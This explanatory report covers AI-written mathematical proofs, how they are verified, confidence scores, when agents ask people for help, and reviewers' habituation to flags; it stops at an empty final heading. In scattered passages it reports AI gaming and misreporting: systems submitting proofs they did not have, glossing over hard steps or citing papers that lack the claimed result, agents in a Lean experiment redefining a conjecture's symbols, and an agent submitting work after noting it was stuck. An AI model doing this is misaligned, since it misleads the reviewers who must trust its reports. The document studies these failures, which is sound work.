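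According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the first batch's solutions nearly impossible to check. They therefore ran the second batch themselves, with formal refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in late May and early June, they gave ten new problems to four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams built using publicly available models. They received 39 of the 40 possible solutions, with one missing because of a technical fault. At least two experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

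Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven problems basically right. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry, yet all four submitted a solution. The rules asked for ten solutions, and none of the four grades, which ran from essentially flawless to rejected, was for admitting that the system had found no proof. A system therefore had no reason to withhold an answer. The same was true of most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined.

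The referees also found that the solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, either by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. This pattern would mislead a reader in a hurry. Several solutions to Problem 2 followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, including its terminology and labels, without citing it.

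### What a withheld answer is worth

This second batch allows a rough estimate of how long it takes to check a proof. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days. If all of them worked both days, they spent 60 expert days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, they spent six expert days on the four failed solutions to Problem 4, which honest refusals would have saved.

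Withholding also has a downside when the proof is right. If checking a proof takes a day and a half and a mathematician would otherwise spend 20 working days on the lemma, the lower edge of the review band is 1.5/20, or 7.5%. They would want to see a proof with a 15% chance of being right, but a strict verifier would withhold it. About 6% of the answers returned in the Erdős study were useful, which is slightly below that threshold, although a quick first reading by a non-specialist takes far less than a day and a half.

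Nobody has measured how much reviewer time Aletheia saves by withholding answers, or how many correct proofs it withholds. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* claims that Aletheia's readiness to report failure made the company's work with mathematicians more efficient, but gives no figure for the hours saved. In the First Proof paper, Feng and colleagues say they suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy, since experts have little time for checking, but they did not survey any researchers. They also did not grade the proofs that the verifier had rejected. A team could find out how many of those are correct by giving its graders a random sample of them mixed in with other proofs, without telling them which were rejected.

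*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports measurements of this for another verifier, OSVerify, by Nie and colleagues. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, presents OSVerify as one of the group's own systems. One test used 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 35 of them valid. The verifiers ran on a deliberately weak model and were allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that any verifier that rejects solutions rejects one valid solution.

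| Verifier | Wrong solutions rejected | Share right among those left |
|---|---|---|
| One model giving one verdict | 0% | 37% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 36% | 47% |
| OSVerify | 58% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62% | 60% |

A single verdict was useless here, because any rule that rejected some wrong solutions also rejected too many valid ones. OSVerify would have kept about 34 wrong solutions from reaching referees while rejecting one valid solution, but 25 wrong solutions would still have reached them. At a day and a half per wrong solution, this would have saved about 50 expert days, though the test did not measure referees' time.

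The agent QED came closer to returning only correct results. According to *QED* (2026), its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who had proposed the problems accepted all 17. By the same calculation as for random checks of confident results, 17 successes out of 17 are consistent with an error rate of up to about 16%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because QED solved only five of its 18 research projects, so several of the accepted proofs likely concern the same problem. The experiment did not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

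### AlphaFold's marks on each part of a result

A proof fails if one step is false, but many other results are useful in parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, called residues. It always delivers a complete structure and gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Biologists usually read this score in four bands.

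| Score | Label | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Accurate enough for many detailed uses, such as studying a binding site |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | The path of the chain is generally right, but side groups may not be |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Treat with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low | Do not interpret the shape; the region may have no fixed structure |

The score, pLDDT, predicts the result of the local distance difference test. That test compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure with those in a structure determined by experiment, and gives the share that agree within set tolerances. A pLDDT of 80 therefore means that AlphaFold predicts a test score of about 80 around that residue, not that the residue has an 80% chance of being in the right place. AlphaFold learned to make this prediction from known structures, of which biologists had collected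 more than 100,000 over several decades.

AlphaFold's predicted accuracy scores are close to the actual scores on average. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) compared the two for about 10,800 protein chains. On the line of best fit, a predicted score of 90 corresponds to an actual score of about 89, and a predicted 70 to about 69. The correlation was 0.76, so the predicted scores also separate good predictions from bad ones fairly well, though individual chains can fall some way off the line.

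These scores help biologists decide which parts of a protein to spend their effort on. A crystallographer, who works out a structure from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, can cut off the low-scoring parts of a prediction and use the rest as a starting model. In the human protein predictions that Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2021, 58% of residues scored above 70 and 36% above 90. A biologist studying a residue that scored 70 or lower can see that the prediction is no substitute for an experiment there.

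The marks cover only what AlphaFold was trained to predict. Two sections of a protein can both have pLDDT scores above 90 while their position relative to each other is wrong, because pLDDT depends only on nearby atoms. AlphaFold gives a second score, the predicted aligned error, which estimates in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) how far off one residue would be if the prediction and the true structure were lined up at another. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some parts with very high scores did not fit them. They recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and confirming them by experiment where details matter.

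Research agents have no record like AlphaFold's to learn from. Each known protein structure gives AlphaFold's developers measured outcomes for hundreds of residues, all scored by the same test. A mathematics agent might get one expert verdict per proof, and experts may disagree about it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts were the results that the company considered significant enough to publish. Disclosing the number of problems attempted was an improvement on OpenAI's August release of ten results, when Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems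 it had tried without success. But the October figures still don't separate withheld errors from correct results that seemed too minor to publish.

In August, every result came with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check step by step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that humans prepared the arguments as manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Liu reports that about half of the manuscripts in the October collection were unverified at release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that the company promised to add more Lean proofs as they became available. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors and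 promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrects them.

Checking the half of the manuscripts without a Lean proof, roughly 360 of them, would take about 540 expert days at a day and a half per proof, or more than two years of one mathematician's work. Readers can see which manuscripts need checking, but not which are most likely to be wrong. A calibrated probability that each one is correct would have helped more, and so would checking a random sample before release and publishing the number of errors.

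Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Together these are 2.4% of the collection, but the true error rate is probably higher, because this figure includes only errors that readers had already found and reported. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which the October release also covered. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

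The evidence on how readers used the marks is anecdotal. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection, and it labelled at least one of the famous results a "serious hallucination". That label deserves little weight, because the GPT models Cuadron and Gupta tested often rejected correct code. None of these accounts shows whether readers started with the machine-checked manuscripts or whether the marks saved them time.

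A mark on each step would help a reader more than one on the whole manuscript. Danus, another system that Liu describes, marks individual statements. Several agents work on parts of a problem, and every statement that the verifier accepts goes into a shared record with the statements it depends on. The system stores plans and guesses separately, and agents may not treat them as true. If someone finds an error in a statement, the system removes that statement and everything that depends on it. In one run, Danus collected 3,157 accepted statements, of which the final theorem needed 499. A later system, Pharos, accepted 273 in a different run, and the final proof used four. A referee with such a record can go straight to the statements that the theorem needs. However, only a model has approved them, and Liu notes that the Danus verifier sometimes accepted false statements.

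### What a formal proof does not certify

A reader who trusts Lean's checking program doesn't need to read a formal proof, however long it is. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement at the top of those lines with the claim in ordinary language. Liu reports that mathematicians disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement matched the informal one. The claim itself also needs careful reading, because the proof concerned fluids under an external force, while the famous prize problem concerns fluids without one. The agents that cheated in Google DeepMind's Lean experiment also exploited the possible mismatch between formal and informal statements, by redefining a conjecture's symbols.

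A formal proof doesn't show who had an idea first. All ten of OpenAI's August results had Lean proofs, yet Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The mathematicians in the Erdős study concluded that formal proofs could not have helped them catch misread questions or missed literature, their two slowest tasks. They also noted that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so an agent that works formally has fewer known results to build on.

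A proof can also be correct without making its significance clear. Liu describes an agent called Rethlas that spent about five hours on a conjecture about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry and networks, and found a counterexample. Mathematicians who studied it turned the construction into a general method that also refuted a related conjecture. The agent had not made this connection. A reader who saw only a "verified" mark on the counterexample would have known it was right but missed most of its value.

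The word "verified" can thus cover several checks that different people would make. A manuscript could state separately whether a computer has checked the proof, who compared the formal statement with the claim, and who searched for earlier work. A team could then send each unfinished check to the right person. A librarian or graduate student might do part of the literature search, but comparing the statements needs a specialist.

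The time it takes to compare a formal statement with the original depends on the problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and released it in Lean, reportedly in 17 million lines, with a short note. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state, so a number theorist could check the formal version against it fairly quickly, as long as the definitions come from a library that mathematicians already trust. A claim about fluids includes conditions on the starting state, the forces and the smoothness of the flow, and an error in any of them could change what the 230,000 lines prove.

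## When an agent should stop and ask a person

An agent that withholds or labels a result has already done the work, but many wrong results start earlier, with a request that leaves something out. Suppose a researcher asks for a comparison on "the cleaned dataset" and the folder holds two of them. If the agent asks which one to use, the researcher can answer in a minute. If it picks the wrong one instead, a reviewer may have to go through the whole analysis to find out why the numbers look odd.

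An agent can decide whether to guess or ask using the same arithmetic that sets the upper edge of the review band. Suppose that answering a question takes five minutes of the researcher's time and a wrong guess wastes four hours. Asking saves time on average whenever the guess has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. Few guesses are safer than that, but asking may still be the wrong choice if the agent can find the answer itself or if other agents are waiting for the researcher.

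Asking a person also resolves only some kinds of uncertainty. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. A researcher can tell the agent which dataset to use in one sentence, but needs much longer to check whether the agent's code is correct.

### Searching, asking or carrying on

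*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent whose task lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, the agent can search existing records for the answer or do a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, which stays open while the agent searches or works. The person is free in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period.

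The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Let p be the chance that they do, and α the chance that a single search finds an answer that is there. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that the answer is there, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches fail, because either the answer isn't there or they all miss it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21, after one failure and to 0.075/0.55, or about 0.14, after two.

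| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records hold the answer | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected saving from that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The last column applies to an agent that has already asked and has no other work. The assumptions are that a period of delay and the person's time for an answer each cost 1, and that the person is free half the time, so the agent expects to wait two periods. A successful search therefore saves 3. If a search costs 0.1, the agent should stop after five failed searches, because a sixth would save only 0.07 on average. In general, it should search while q(k)(η + w/a) > c, where η is the cost of an answer, w the cost of a period's delay and c the cost of a search.

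A separate threshold sets how many searches should fail before the agent asks at all. It rises with how much the notification itself disturbs the person. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if the disturbance is set at 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. When the disturbance is small, the best agent asks before searching and then keeps searching until the person gets to its question.

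It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to ask later. Wang and colleagues proved that it should sometimes ask sooner. A search uses time that the agent could have spent on the other work, whereas a person can answer while the agent carries on. They illustrate this with a case in which one search settles whether the records hold the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, and a notification costs 1. The other costs stay the same. Their model gives these expected total costs:

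| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, and no searching after it has asked | 3.60 | 4.00 |

In the second row, the person is free half the time. When they are free, they answer while the agent does its other work, so the task takes one period. When they aren't, the agent searches, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. In the third row, the software makes the agent stop searching once it has asked. That makes asking early worse, so the agent should hold its question back.

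Asking before searching lowers the total cost only slightly here, but it raises the share of cases in which the person answers a question from 50% to 75%. A team that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore prefer searching first, which is the worse policy. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the best number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The option to withdraw a question lowered the cost in all of them.

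### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, the others wait while that person answers one of them. Wang and colleagues proved that no score based only on a question's own urgency and its own chance of being settled by a search will always put the questions in the best order.

Their example has three tasks, no other work, and a person who is always free but answers only one question per period. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of settling A and a 10% chance of settling B, but only the person can settle C. Searches, notifications and answers carry very small penalties.

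| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A first because it is urgent and B's probable wait does little harm. With C also in the queue, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting. If the person instead answers B while A's agent searches, three times in four only C is left waiting. Adding C doesn't change A or B, so a score computed from each task alone would keep them in the same order.

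An exact solution becomes too large to compute as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks. They define the pairwise price of shared attention as the extra loss when two tasks share one person instead of each having its own. Suppose two tasks both need an answer, each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is free half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. Their policy adds up these prices to estimate the future loss from each possible plan, then picks the plan with the lowest total.

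The policy was tested on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, which are small enough for a computer to find the true optimum.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent decides as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
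| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Most of the saving comes from each agent weighing whether to search or ask a person. Coordinating the agents adds only about 1% in these small sets. In larger simulations, its contribution rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A researcher with four agents could probably do without coordination, but a few experts answering questions for a whole department's agents would gain more from it.

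In a case study, agents running on the model gpt-6.1-sol chose suppliers for a buyer who had not stated the latest acceptable delivery date. A search returned six documents, most or all of them misleading, such as outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other rules in one. Its largest saving over agents deciding alone was 11.2%, when the person, simulated by a script, was rarely free and searches were expensive. That figure averages only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied so much between them (a standard deviation of 27 points) that chance could explain the result. Wang and colleagues also evaluated each decision within their model, and those results clearly favoured the policy.

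The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is right, and that the team knows p, α and a. With the errors tested in these three values, the cost averaged less than 0.8% above the optimum, though it was 10% above for one set of tasks. For research, it matters more that the model assumes an agent never acts on a guess. Real agents often guess, as the experiments below show, and the model gives no rule for when a guess is good enough.

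### Handing over when success looks unlikely

An agent may be unable to do a task even when it has all the information it needs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that re-estimates its chance of success as it works and hands the task to a stronger model when that is worthwhile. The paper does not study handing the task to a person, but the same calculation applies if the person takes it over.

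The agent starts with the success rate for similar tasks, say 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each step provides a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27%. The team has to learn these ratios from past runs with known outcomes, because a model can assign high probabilities to its tokens and still be wrong.

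If the agent had to choose now between handing over and finishing alone, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

h − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where h is the chance that the helper gets it right, γ the cost of the handover, L the cost of a wrong answer, and κ the cost of each of the remaining T − t steps. At the last step, only h − γ/L is left. For a person who is right 95% of the time and needs two hours, with 40 hours lost to a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.05, or 90%. A helper who is always right gives 95%, which is the upper edge of the review band.

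Before the last step, this rule hands tasks over too readily because it ignores what the next few steps might reveal. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 62% of tasks at the first token. A rule that also counted the value of waiting handed over 40% of tasks in total and reached 96.0% accuracy, while the simpler rule reached 93.4% and cost more. The better rule's threshold stayed below 0.08 for most of the run and rose to 0.75 only at the end, because each extra token cost almost nothing.

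The benefit depends on calibration because the agent compares its own estimate with the threshold. Shaikh proved that, when the threshold is set where handing over and carrying on have the same expected loss, the expected loss from bad estimates is at most the amount at stake, L, times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate possible from the same signals. With 40 hours at stake and an average gap of 0.05, the loss is at most two hours per decision. Calibration alone doesn't close the gap, since an agent that always reports the base rate is calibrated but ignores the signals.

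Confident errors did the most damage in the simulation. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed help just as often. Software agents make many confident errors. A rule that hands a task to a person when the agent's confidence is below 70% would have missed most of the failures that Kaddour and colleagues recorded.

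Shaikh also ran a small test on real models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted 257 short programming tasks and could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. With handover in mid-answer, the pair solved 74.7% and generated about as many tokens as the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned hopeless answers early. This comparison ignores the larger model's greater compute per token. Both models failed on 43 tasks, so handing those over would not have helped. The test used a fixed threshold instead of the optimal rule, on tasks far shorter than research work. On the longer tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, falling confidence did not predict failure.

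Wang and colleagues trace these ideas to Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh costs and benefits before it engages a user, and to Scerri and colleagues, who in 2002 modelled handovers to people who may take a long time to respond. In 2023, roboticists used conformal prediction to let a robot decide when to ask for help. The team collects past situations in which it knows the right action, and sets a cutoff that the right action's score would have passed in, say, 90% of them. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose score passes the cutoff. It acts if only one is left and asks if several are. As long as new situations resemble the old ones, the right action is among those kept about 90% of the time, even when the scores are poor, but poor scores leave more actions on the list, so the robot asks more often.

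### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent can only ask about a gap that it has noticed. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and needed three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B did not ask and wrote code that sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

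Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents on 300 longer tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. People removed or muddled information in each task, creating an average of 3.8 gaps, which were missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The agents could ask questions of a language model that simulated a person. It gave the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

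| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| *Software repairs* | | | | |
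| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

On database queries, these shares imply that GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task, Claude Opus 4.6 about four and Gemini 3.1 Pro about six, if each relevant question was about a different gap. So the agent that asked the fewest questions failed most often, but asking more didn't guarantee success, since almost two thirds of Gemini's questions were irrelevant.

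Trinh and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately harsh by keeping only tasks on which agents almost always failed without asking, so missing a single gap is enough to make an attempt fail. When a task has four gaps, an agent that asks about each one 61% of the time will catch them all in only about 14% of attempts. In ordinary work, a sensible guess often turns out fine, so the results are better evidence that agents overlook gaps than of how often missing one ruins a real project.

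In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. A team could catch some of these cases by having a program search the reasoning for such statements before it accepts a result.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software. Even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A team whose people are busy would need a larger penalty, or it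 would train its agents to ask as many as three useless questions for each good one.

Using a separate agent to look for missing information also helps. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed details from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and had one agent look for the gaps while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and came much closer to the results of agents given full instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems, so some agents in Edwards and Schuster's experiment may have filled the gaps from memory.

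*CONTRA* (2026) argues that agents often miss necessary questions when the model itself decides whether to ask, as in Edwards and Schuster's system. Its method instead looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. In its developers' own comparison, with a limit of five questions per task, it had the best combined score for asking relevant questions and finding gaps on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

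A team can also write the decision rule into the agent's instructions. Matsnev had agents rate at each step how much the request left open, from 0 for a goal with exactly one correct solution to 1 for a goal that lacks critical details. A rating of 0.5 meant that the user probably had a preference they hadn't stated. If the rating reached a threshold, the agent had to ask. A team could raise this threshold when its people are busy. Adding such ratings may slightly lower the agents' success rate. Wang and colleagues describe a similar practice at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust the thresholds in its customer-service agents' escalation rules when it is short of staff.

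### When the answer arrives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it automatically when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results measure the value of the information, not the agents' skill at requesting it. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

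| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Short tasks with online tools* | | | | | |
| What to deliver | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| *Software repairs* | | | | | |
| What to deliver | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

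On the short tasks, information about the goal lost nearly all its value by the middle of the run. On software repairs, even late information helped, perhaps because an agent can still rewrite a fix near the end. This result, from Gulati and colleagues' own data, contradicts their statement that information arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. Each figure rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. The success rate was higher when data arrived 10% of the way through the run (100%) than when the agent had full information from the start, which shows how much chance affects these results.

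Asking every question at the start would not work, because many gaps only become visible once the agent has opened the files. In one of HiL-Bench's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it could read the task description but not look at the database, compared with 61% when it could explore. A reasonable rule for a research agent would be to confirm the goal within its first few actions and to ask about datasets and settings as soon as it comes across them.

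Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. The tasks imitated office work, and each lacked some information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – |

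The first questions all came too late to help much with clarifying a goal. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which is debatable because every task was missing something, though some of the gaps were harmless. Its questions were also more specific than Claude's. For example, it asked whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. Even so, it succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The tasks were so hard that even agents with complete instructions mostly failed, so these success rates are weak evidence about the quality of the questions.

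### Simulated users and real ones

Some tests let a simulated user do more than answer questions. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) is a system in which a person and a group of agents plan and carry out tasks together. Its developers tested it with GPT-4o agents on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and file handling. In one version, the simulated user also ran on GPT-4o but had notes on how to solve each task. In another, it ran on the stronger o4-mini without notes.

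| | No user | User with notes | User with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 30.3% | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Tasks in which the agents asked for help | – | 10% | 4.3% |
| Questions per task in which they asked | – | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Questions can't explain the gain from the simulated user with notes, because the agents asked only about 18 in total and solved about 35 more tasks. The user also commented on the agents' plans before they started, and gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks when the agents had none. In 6% of the tasks in which the agents did give a final answer, the user had accidentally revealed the correct one. The result is better evidence for reviewing a plan at the start than for asking questions along the way. The developers had instructed the agents to do their best before asking, which helps explain why they asked so rarely.

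Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One said an agent recommending restaurants should have asked about budget and diet. Two preferred to get several questions at once, which would suit a researcher who checks on agents a few times a day. The model by Wang and colleagues doesn't cover batches of questions, because it allows only one answer per period.

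Evidence from everyday work suggests that agents' questions already compete for people's attention. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which users ran several agents at once and stepped in when one needed clarification, review or correction. In one case, an agent building a sales report asked which time zone defines a business day, while another asked whether customers could combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both stopped work until the same person replied. Wang and colleagues also cite an October 2026 internal study at Anthropic, in which employees described competing requests from their agents and had begun building tools to sort them.

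## How reviewers respond to flags and confidence scores

Even an agent that sorts its results well can leave a team worse off if people start ignoring its flags or stop looking closely at unflagged results.

### When flags do harm

Suppose an agent delivers 100 results and 10 of them are wrong. Reviewers who spend equal time on each result catch half of the errors. If the agent flags doubtful results, reviewers check those more closely and catch 90% of the errors among them, but they skim the rest and catch only 20% of the errors there.

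| Wrong results with a flag | Caught among flagged results | Caught among the rest | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags in use | – | – | 5.0 |
| 4 of 10 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 of 10 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 8 of 10 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

An agent that flags four of the ten errors slightly harms the team, even though all its flags are justified. Let e be the share of errors that reviewers catch without flags, m the share they catch among flagged results, and u the share they catch among unflagged results. Flags help when they cover more than (e − u)/(m − u) of the errors, which is 43% here. If reviewers stayed alert enough to catch 40% of the errors among unflagged results, flags would help once they covered more than 20%.

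Reviewers may also tire of flags. If an agent flags six errors, its flags stop helping once reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors among flagged results. Frequent false alarms could well push reviewers below that rate, and an agent that is poor at telling right results from wrong ones raises many. If the scores of right and wrong results follow two bell curves of equal width, an agent with an AUROC of 0.71 that flags 6 of the 10 wrong results also flags about 27 of the 90 right ones, so about four in five of its flags are false alarms.

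That AUROC is realistic. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most published values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the model instead flagged every answer it had discarded, it would flag about 62 of every 100 answers, and 39 of those 62 would be right.

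### Reviewers of agent-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that people check agents' work less closely as they get used to it. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects. The 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

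| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so the later ones were probably not much easier to review.

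Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. That argument is weak. A reviewer who approves a change has fewer faults to comment on, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read just as carefully. A reviewer with good reason to think an agent is usually right should also spend less time checking its work, as the review band implies. The companies updated all four main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so we cannot tell from the data whether more faults got through.

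*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found a similar difference in what reviewers write. When human reviewers commented on code by people, 31% of their comments sought to understand the code, compared with 17% when they commented on code by agents. Reviewers may be less curious about agents' code, or see little point in asking an agent questions.

### Experiments with displayed confidence

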